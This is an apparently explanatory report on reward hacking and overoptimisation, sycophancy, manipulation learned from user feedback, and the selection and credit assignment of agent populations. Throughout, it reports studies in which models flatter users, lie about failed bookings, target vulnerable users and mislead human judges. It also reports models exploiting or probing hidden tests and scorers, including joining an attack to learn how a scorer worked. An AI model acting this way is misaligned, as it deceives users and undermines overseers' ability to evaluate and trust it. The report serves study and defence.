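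Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, as that explanation suggests, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. Developers can also collect fresh judgements as the agent changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. In their runs, the widely used penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

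Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. Later work found that leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted them too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

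Second, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, responses vary in true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, the developer has $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt, and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

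$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $pM$ = 1,000, the data can support a divergence of about 7.6 and a gain of 3.9. A thousand times as much data supports a divergence of 14.5 and a gain of 5.4, so the policy can move nearly twice as far, but the maximum gain rises by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation.

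Aouad and colleagues also cite research in which ensembles and pessimism reduced overoptimisation. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, and a pessimistic rule lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain, for instance by taking the lowest of the models' scores. This should catch errors that only one model makes, but it can't catch errors that all the models share, and AI judges have many errors in common.

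All these experiments treat the gold reward as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has another source of error, the gap between what people approve of and what they want.

### Thumbs and flattery

OpenAI ran into that gap when an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) presents the reward based on thumbs data as one of several probable causes. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked good when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the thumbs data had probably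 amplified the shift.

Adding a useful signal can make a flattering answer beat a candid one if the signal has too much weight. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. It wins whenever thumbs ratings have a weight above one third.

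OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Its trials with a small number of users also looked good, but they partly relied on thumbs ratings, so they shared the new reward's error. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since called that the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural concerns block a release even when the numbers look good. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI published no figures for the weights or the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

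### Finding the users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of user feedback in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The users wanted emotional support, a booking, advice about a risky choice or an answer to a political question.

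Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model started with safety training. When a booking failed, for example, the simulated user could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A user who approves such a message does so before finding out whether the ticket exists.

In the emotional-support task, Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. If these users reward only encouragement and the rest reward only good advice, good advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average, and tailored answers earn 1.00. This small increase rewards the model for reversing the advice it gives to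 the vulnerable 2%.

A population average is therefore a poor way to detect this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with that share of vulnerable users. The firm would do better to sample conversations separately for each kind of user, and to draw them from the training data, which contains the cues the model learned.

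Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm:

| Remedy | What it was meant to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mix in safety data, up to 75% of the total | Learning harmful replies at all | Little less harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Let GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data | Rewarding harm that users had approved | Often less harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and talked users out of booking |

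With the filter in place, agents no longer earned a reward for lying about bookings, but they could earn one by raising doubts about the weather at the destination, which the filter did not catch.

All the feedback was simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of it is unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn to target a small group of users if that group rewards harm, but they don't measure how many real users reward it. Using paid raters unknown to the agent is a simple precaution here too, though the agent can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

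### More convincing, no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

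For the passages, the training reward came from one of two versions of a reward model, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Arena.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
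| General preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, where each question had only two possible answers, the judges made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work than on the original's, so they were not getting careless. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

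The programming result is evidence about metrics as much as about ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the task's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their judges also relied on a few simple tests. The reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). A model trained on a weak metric learned to fool people who checked programs in much the same way. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge had written, though the model had never seen them.

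When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The obvious remedy is to use a full set of tests where one exists. Inspecting the model's internals was not an adequate substitute, because a detector that had found deliberately planted faults in another model almost perfectly did little better than chance on this one.

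### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also exploit a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues recall a well-known case from 2016 in which an agent steering a boat in a racing game earned points by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. The game counted the points correctly, but its designers had not ruled out earning them this way.

Tests for code leave similar gaps. An audit cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that 25–28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper tested how such gaps affect training by training small models on 250 Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred newer ones. The original tests overstated performance by 8.37 points, but the model trained with the newer, stronger tests ended only 0.20 points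 ahead on new problems. Most of the wrong programs were ones that the untrained model already wrote, and they looked like honest attempts. These results are reassuring about small models in short runs of 400 steps, but they provide little evidence about a capable agent that can read and edit files.

Developers have several ways to close such gaps, each suited to a different fault:

- If nobody knows where the tests are weak, developers can sample solutions before training and see which pass the usual tests but fail a stricter set. In the same study, this cheap audit predicted well which tasks would later pay for wrong programs.
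- A verifier may itself have bugs, such as accepting printed text as proof that a program works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches for these by attacking the verifier with bad answers before any model trains on it.
- Agents find exploits that the designers did not imagine. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes loops in which one program attacks a verifier and another repairs it.
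- Developers may not notice that an agent is cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in tasks and automatically records when an agent uses them. Impossible tasks serve a similar purpose, because any pass must be an exploit, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents given such tasks often exploit the tests.

The damage may also spread beyond the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites this finding and suggests that the effect depends on the model cheating, rather than honestly writing a wrong program. If so, the firm should worry more about one agent that tampers with its tests than about many whose wrong programs happen to pass weak tests.

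### When the examiner has to decide what counts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

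| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

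These evaluation figures also matter for training and selection. An honest model with a 30-hour horizon would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule and below it under the other two. A training run that rewards every pass without checking how the agent got it follows the third rule by default.

An agent's interest in its scorer can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

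### Are metrics safer because they are objective?

A score is objective if everyone who applies the rule gets the same number, but an objective score, like the boat's, may not track the goal. Ratings reward what looks good to the rater, while metrics reward whatever the check fails to exclude.

Metrics have the advantage that developers can often repair them. Once someone finds a program that passes wrongly, a new test can exclude it in every later attempt, with almost no extra work. A person's weakness for confident arguments is much harder to repair. Exploits of metrics are also often easy to recognise, since anyone who reads a patch that returns stored answers can see what is wrong with it, whereas an exploit of human ratings has already got past a human reader. *Autonomous Research Agents* adds that agreement with the truth falls sharply once a program can no longer verify the reward.

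Ratings are useful because people can object to things nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that its evaluations could not detect, and the maintainers in METR's earlier study rejected patches that had passed every test. But this works only when raters can see what the agent did and have time to understand it. The simulated customers could not see that their booking had failed, and Wen and colleagues' judges had only a few minutes.

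Neither tests nor reviewers are safer in general. Thorough hidden tests are safer than a hurried reviewer, but a careful reviewer with access to the files is safer than three simple tests. The programming experiment showed that using both helps less than it seems to if the reviewer checks the same things as the tests. The firm's audits therefore need evidence the agent was not trained on, such as new tests written by another engineer or a review by someone who has an hour to spend on it.

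Audits also need to continue during training. In the example with five behaviours, a random sample of 100 patches has only about a 10% chance of including the trick before training starts. At $\lambda = 1$ the chance is 97%, and the agent is still much better than it was before training. If the auditor recognises the trick, the firm can fix the tests before further training makes the agent worse.

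## How well do ratings pick out the best agents in a population?

A firm can improve a population of agents without using ratings to train any of them. It can rate every variant, keep the few with the highest ratings, make altered copies of those, and repeat. This works if the ratings identify the better agents and the copies inherit what made their parents better.

Agents can inherit much, but not all, of their parents' performance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* examined a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which agents whose parents had scored 10 points higher on the tests scored about 6.5 points higher themselves. Luck in the parents' scores probably accounts for some of the 3.5-point gap, since the system tested each agent only once.

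### Why the winner is worse than its rating

Suppose that the agents' true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each rating adds an independent, normally distributed error that also has a standard deviation of 1. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.5. If the firm picks the highest-rated of $n$ agents, the winner's true quality exceeds the population's mean by an average of

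$$G = z_n\,\sigma_q\sqrt{\rho}$$

where $z_n$ is the average size of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\rho$ is the reliability of the ratings. For 50 agents, $z_n$ is 2.25. With perfect measurement the winner would therefore be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, but with one rating per agent it is only 2.25 × √0.5 = 1.59 above.

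The winner's rating is much higher than its quality. Ratings vary more than quality does, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the highest of 50 ratings averages 2.25 × 1.41 = 3.18 above the mean, and half of that lead is luck.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) takes its title from the term. The top-rated agent is still the best choice, because no other agent has a higher expected quality. The harm comes when the firm uses the inflated rating as a standard for later agents. Suppose it replaces the winner only with a child rated above 3.18. A child with a true quality of 2.09, an improvement of 0.5, would be rated above 3.18 only about 14% of the time. The firm can avoid this by rating the winner again and using only the new ratings.

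Measured results have the same problem, usually on a smaller scale. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that an agent's results on the same tasks differ between runs even at temperature zero, where a language model always chooses its most likely next word. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run, the changes in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, while variation between repeat tests could alone produce a standard deviation of about 3.3. That implies a reliability of about 0.79, far higher than is usual for a single human rating.

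In *The View from Nowhere*, researchers evolved coding agents by two methods, selected the agent with the best results on 60 tasks, and then tested it five more times on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Method | Tasks solved when selected | Mean of five new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Group-Evolving Agents | 43 | 39.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Population-Centered Evolution | 45 | 42.2 |
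| Polyglot | Group-Evolving Agents | 54 | 55.2 |
| Polyglot | Population-Centered Evolution | 60 | 57.6 |

Both winners on SWE-bench lost about three tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in six languages, one winner gained slightly, and the other had a perfect score that could not rise.

### How to spend 200 ratings

A firm with a fixed number of ratings can spread them over many agents or concentrate them on a few. More agents give it a better chance of having an excellent one, while more ratings per agent make it easier to recognise. With the same assumptions as before, $k$ ratings of each agent have a reliability of $k/(k+1)$, and 200 ratings give these results:

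| Agents | Ratings of each | Reliability | Winner with perfect measurement | Winner with these ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.51 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

Rating 100 agents twice each is best, but rating 50 agents four times each is almost as good. If each agent costs anything to build or run, the firm should probably use 50 agents.

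The best way to divide 200 ratings between more agents and more ratings per agent depends on the kind of error. As a population improves, its members often become more alike and a single rating becomes less reliable. If its reliability falls to 0.2, rating 50 agents four times gives a winner 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.23 for rating 200 agents once. Errors that all raters share favor rating more agents, because extra ratings of the same agent don't remove them. With a shared error as large as the individual one, 200 agents rated once and 100 rated twice both give 1.59, and 50 rated four times give 1.50.

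Adding an automatic score improves the selection more than changing how the ratings are split among agents. Suppose the firm has a test suite whose results correlate with true quality at only 0.5. It builds 200 agents, keeps the 50 that score highest on the tests, and has reviewers rate each of those four times. The winner is then about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.05 for the best split of the same 200 ratings without the tests. This assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors, and that no agent has learned to exploit the tests.

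A short initial screen can have a low passing threshold. In *The View from Nowhere*, a new agent had to solve at least one of ten SWE-bench tasks, or four of ten Polyglot tasks, before the researchers tested it on 50 more. A threshold that low mostly removes agents whose last modification broke them.

### People as breeders

People selected members of populations by eye long before language models. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on the subject. The field began in 1986 with Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, insect-like line drawings. A user picked the drawing to breed from, and the program mutated the genes that set the number and angles of its branches.

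The artist Karl Sims then evolved images in the same way. According to Kruse and Connor (2016), in *Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds*, he argued that people could produce highly complex results without understanding how the program made them. Other researchers evolved hearing aid settings and a coffee blend. A program adjusted the blend of five kinds of bean until professional tasters couldn't tell it from the target coffee.

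Selection by eye is most useful to people who can recognise good work but can't produce it. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people lit a computer-generated scene either by hand or by choosing among evolved versions. Choosing helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but gave experienced designers no significant advantage.

The main obstacle was rater fatigue. A population could be no larger than the number of pictures that fitted on a screen, or the number of sounds a listener could remember. Takagi put the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations. Rating 20 pictures in each of 20 generations takes 400 ratings.

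Researchers tried to make each rating easier by offering fewer grades, and users who chose from five or seven grades got less tired than users who chose from 100. In simulations, the coarser scale slowed progress significantly only after several tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a real user would have given up.

Other researchers tried to predict the ratings. One system learned from a user's past ratings, predicted scores for 200 candidates and showed the user only the best 10. Under the formula above, the winner averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean if a user rates 10 random candidates once each, and about 1.9 if predictions that correlate with quality at 0.5 first narrow 200 candidates to 10. That is nearly as good as if the user had rated all 200. The gains were harder to get in practice. Takagi reports that one method of arranging candidates by predicted rating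 did well in simulation but did not significantly reduce real users' fatigue.

A judge model is a modern version of this predictor and can score every candidate in every generation. Human fatigue then no longer limits the population size, but the judge's systematic preferences influence many more rounds of selection than those of a person who gets tired.

### Comparing agents rated at different times

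Takagi also noticed that users rate candidates relative to the others in the same generation, so identical work can get different ratings at different times. A firm that keeps an archive of old agents can therefore end up breeding from an early agent that was rated highly only because its rivals were broken. Feedback given relative to each agent's own habits can't rank agents even within one generation.

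The simplest precaution is to give all the agents the same tasks and the same reviewers. If differences in task difficulty add a variance of 3 to the scores and everything else adds 1, comparing two agents on different tasks takes four times as many tasks as comparing them on the same ones, for the same precision.

Developers sometimes need to change the tasks as agents improve. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that write mathematical proofs evolved on a changing set of 76 tasks. The researchers therefore also tested selected agents from different generations on 244 fixed problems. With ratings, the firm can compare generations by including old agents' patches in every new batch.

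Reviewers can also compare the agents directly, and the results can be turned into scores. Elo scores change after each contest, so the final scores depend partly on the order of the contests. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, uses all the results at once to estimate the strengths that best explain who won. As in the usual model for learning from comparisons, the chance that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The first agent's strength minus the second's equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the first wins.

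Suppose reviewers prefer variant A to B in 7 of 10 contests and B to C in 6 of 10. The fitted strengths differ by ln(7/3) = 0.85 between A and B and by ln(6/4) = 0.41 between B and C. The model predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, even though reviewers never compared the two.

Ratings can compare all the agents only if a chain of contests connects them. If each generation competes only within itself, ratings can't show whether the fifth generation is better than the first. A single rating per agent also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can easily happen when agents have different specialities.

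### REvolve

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used contests judged by people to evolve reward functions, the formulas that compute an agent's reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions per generation as short programs, and each was used to train an agent in simulation to drive a car, run on two legs or open a door with a robot hand.

In each of seven generations, ten people each compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. For each pair, they chose the better agent and ticked boxes to show what it did well or badly. The system converted the choices into Elo scores and kept a new reward function if its score was at least the average of its group. Functions with higher scores were more likely to become parents. GPT-4 then changed one part of a parent, or combined parts of two, guided by the ticked comments.

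People also compared agents from different generations, which made the Elo scores comparable across generations. Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings partly because raters would have had to adjust their scales as the agents improved.

They tested this system against several others. REvolve Auto selected reward functions by a hand-written formula for success at the task, and replaced the comments with statistics from training. Eureka, an earlier system, changed only the best function in each generation and discarded the rest. A fresh group of people then compared the best agents from each system:

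| Source of the agent | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve leads its automatic version, REvolve Auto, by 46 to 72 Elo points, so people would prefer its agent in about 57–60% of contests. This lead is modest, and it is measured by people's votes, which REvolve had also used to select its agents. Stronger evidence is that REvolve also scored higher on the hand-written formula, which only REvolve Auto had used for selection.

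The experiment doesn't show that the votes caused the improvement, because people also supplied the comments. Each result rests on only two runs. In a new simulation with heavier traffic, a car trained on the evolved driving reward lasted an average of only 135 steps out of 1,000. Eureka's car lasted 99, while a human driver completed all 1,000.

Human judgement took much less time than training. Watching 200 pairs of videos takes about four hours if the clips play one after another, whereas training one generation of drivers took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours. When candidates take this long to train, it makes sense to have few of them and judge each one many times. With 200 comparisons, each of the 16 new agents could appear in up to 25.

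### Selecting on measured results

Populations selected on measured results can run for longer, because a program scores them instead of a person, who would tire. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced an influential method, population-based training, in 2017. It trains many neural networks at once with different settings, such as how much each update changes the network. In one version, the system regularly replaces a network in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, then multiplies the copy's settings by 0.8 or 1.2. The networks learn in the usual way between replacements, while selection tunes the settings that ordinary learning does not change.

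DeepMind later trained 30 agents in this way to play a video-game version of capture the flag. It selected agents based on match wins, and this selection also tuned how much reward each agent received for events within a match. REvolve also evolved rewards, but based selection on votes instead of wins.

The self-modifying coding agents of 2026 usually keep the same underlying language model and evolve the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control program around the model. Both methods in *The View from Nowhere* selected parent agents by their test results. Group-Evolving Agents let two selected parents share their records. Population-Centered Evolution also had a model look for patterns in the whole population's attempts at a task. On one task, 6 of 17 attempts had succeeded and 10 had ended with an empty patch, so the next agent got a check for empty patches and a limited number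 of chances to repair them.

Starting from the same agent, with the same models and number of generations, the two methods produced these results on tasks that evolution had not used:

| Tasks | Starting agent | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-Centered Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (140) | 70 | 98 | 102 |
| Polyglot (165) | 103 | 149 | 160 |

Both methods greatly improved the starting agent. The four-task difference between them on SWE-bench could easily be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once.

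Further Polyglot runs suggest that knowing why agents fail matters at least as much as choosing good parents. All versions chose parents by the same rule, but by the third generation, the best agents from versions that used evidence from the whole population had solved 95–98% of the tasks, compared with 80–85% for versions without it. Most versions had only one run. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* notes that an agent's score doesn't show how to combine its useful parts with another agent's, which helps to explain the difference. In REvolve, the ticked comments supplied some of that information.

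### What selection does to diversity

Selection makes a population less varied, and more accurate selection reduces variety more. If the firm keeps the best 20% of its agents using perfect measurement, their mean quality rises by 1.40 standard deviations, but the variance in quality falls from 1 to 0.22. With one noisy rating per agent, the mean rises by only 0.99 standard deviations and the variance falls to 0.61. Noisy ratings preserve more variety because the firm mistakenly keeps more of the worse agents.

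Ratings can also remove useful variety. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a judge that repeatedly favours familiar edits can suppress the unusual lines of development that an archive is meant to keep. A test gives an unusual solution the same credit as a familiar one if both pass. But tests can also narrow a population, because agents repeatedly selected on the same tasks may adapt to those tasks in particular.

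Selecting agents by an overall average, whether of ratings or of test results, can also eliminate specialists. One of the firm's variants might fix only half of all bugs but be the only one that can fix timing faults. The firm would lose that variant if it kept only the agents with the best averages, but not if it kept the best agent for each kind of bug.

Other methods protect variety more indirectly. REvolve divided its reward functions among 13 groups that evolved separately, with occasional exchanges between them. Parents among the Lean proof agents were chosen by a rule like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which favours parents with few children. The rule also counted children still waiting for evaluation, so that one family couldn't take over within a single generation. REvolve's lead over Eureka may come partly from keeping more than the current best reward function, but REvolve also combined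 pairs of parents, which Eureka did not.

*The View from Nowhere* gives better evidence for keeping mediocre agents. In its three Polyglot runs of Population-Centered Evolution, the largest improvements of a child over its parent were 17, 19 and 18 tasks. Those parents had solved only 42, 37 and 41 of the 60 tasks, below the median of their populations at the time. Breeding only from the current best agent would have missed all three improvements. Yet in two of the runs, nearly all the later agents had the same early agent as a parent, so the method didn't need a wide variety of parents.

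The same study also measured how many tasks at least one member of the population could solve. On Polyglot, every population under Group-Evolving Agents solved all 60 tasks between its members, while the best individual agents solved an average of 51. Much of this gap may reflect luck rather than members specialising in different tasks. When the researchers retested the best agent from the main run five times, it solved every task at least once, although it averaged only 55 per test. A firm that wants to keep an agent for a rare skill should therefore first check that it can solve those tasks again.

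## What happens when agents share a score, compete for ratings or rate one another?

The firm can score each of its twenty variants separately if each works alone and someone outside the population does the scoring. Often neither condition holds. Agents on a team produce one result together, agents that sell or campaign gain only what their rivals lose, and agents that rate one another both give and receive scores.

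### Dividing a team's result

Suppose three agents fix a bug together. A finder locates the faulty line, a writer writes the patch, and a checker finds and removes a security hole. The patch passes 36 of 40 tests, so the team scores 0.9. The simplest training signal gives all three agents 0.9, but an agent that does nothing would earn as much as its teammates.

The difference reward is the team's result with the agent minus the result without it:

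$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

where $G$ is the result of the whole team and $G_{-i}$ is the result without agent $i$. Suppose that without the finder the writer has to guess where the fault is, and the patch passes 20 tests. Without the writer there is no patch and the result is 0. No test covers the security hole, so the result without the checker is still 0.9.

| Agent | Result without it | Difference reward | Reviewer's rating |
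|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Writer | 0 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Checker | 0.9 | 0 | 5 |

The difference rewards add up to 1.3, more than the team earned, because the finder's work is useful only if the writer uses it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the result exactly. It gives each agent the average of what it adds across every order in which the team could have assembled. The finder adds nothing if it joins before the writer and 0.4 if it joins after, so it gets 0.2. The writer adds 0.5 without the finder and 0.9 with it, so it gets 0.7. But the firm needs a result for every possible subset of the team, which means 8 for three agents and over a million for twenty.

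A difference reward pushes an agent in the same direction as a shared one. The finder can't affect what the team would have done without it, so any action that raises the team's result by 0.1 also raises the finder's difference reward by 0.1. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that signals of this kind can help only by reducing noise. Under a shared reward, each agent's update also reflects the luck of all its teammates. If the shared reward is the sum of nine independent contributions, and luck gives each a variance of 1, the reward has a variance of 9. An agent's own contribution has a variance of 1, so measuring it with the same precision takes about a ninth as many attempts. In an experiment that Ben-Gal and Tong preregistered, nine agents learned faster from a contribution signal than from a shared reward,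 and tolerated twice the learning rate.

A careless estimate of the missing term can make the reward noisier. If the firm reruns the whole team without one agent, the other eight agents' luck changes too, and the difference between the two scores has a variance of 9 + 8 = 17. It is better to keep the teammates' work fixed and change only what the agent did. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) credits difference rewards to a 2001 paper by Wolpert and Tumer, who replaced one agent's action with a fixed default. It adds that this is easier with language-model teams when the text record contains everything that matters, because developers can go back to one message, change it and let the team continue from there.

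These reruns take a lot of computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a method called C3 that estimates the effect of removing or replacing each message, which takes more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by building the comparison mostly from attempts the team has already generated.

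Ratings can divide credit among agents without reruns. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a language model acts as a coach and grades every action of every agent from 0 to 10. The coach's input is the agent's role, the information the agent had, the action and any error messages. If the finder names the wrong file and the writer's patch then crashes, the coach can mark down the finder rather than the writer. Only the last agent's final action came with a known answer, so the other grades depended on the coach's judgement.

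Ratings can credit useful work that a difference reward misses, but they can also credit useless work. The checker in the example gets a difference reward of 0, but a reviewer who understands the security hole gives it a 5. If the checker had instead written a long report that the writer ignored, its difference reward would also be 0, and a hurried reviewer might still give it a 4. The firm can tell these cases apart by applying the difference formula to ratings. A reviewer grades the patch with and without the checker's changes, not knowing which is which. Repairing the hole might raise the grade from 2 to 4, whereas an ignored report would leave the patch and its grade unchanged. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes a more general theoretical framework, which uses Shapley values to turn any evaluation of the whole team, including a rubric score, into credit for agents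 and their messages. Research on the subject is young, and only 6 of the 69 papers on dividing credit counted in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) dealt with several agents.

Some systems have several agents attempt the same job, then select one result and reward only the agent that produced it. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this signal is biased, because an agent also gains by taking the reward from a teammate. Suppose agent A's patch is worth 0.8 and agent B's is worth 0.7. If B learns to make its patch look better and the system picks it, B's reward rises from 0 to 0.7 while the team's result falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

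### Competing for an audience

Agents that sell products or campaign for votes always face this incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the votes of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social-media posts from news articles. Each of these three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

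For each training item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom wrote down their thoughts and chose a message. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts.

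El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version. They used GPT-4o to check the messages against their source material and flag false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
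| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the source described a case for a sports watch without naming its material. The untrained model didn't name it either, but the model trained with text feedback added "soft and flexible silicone". In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common in both models. El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

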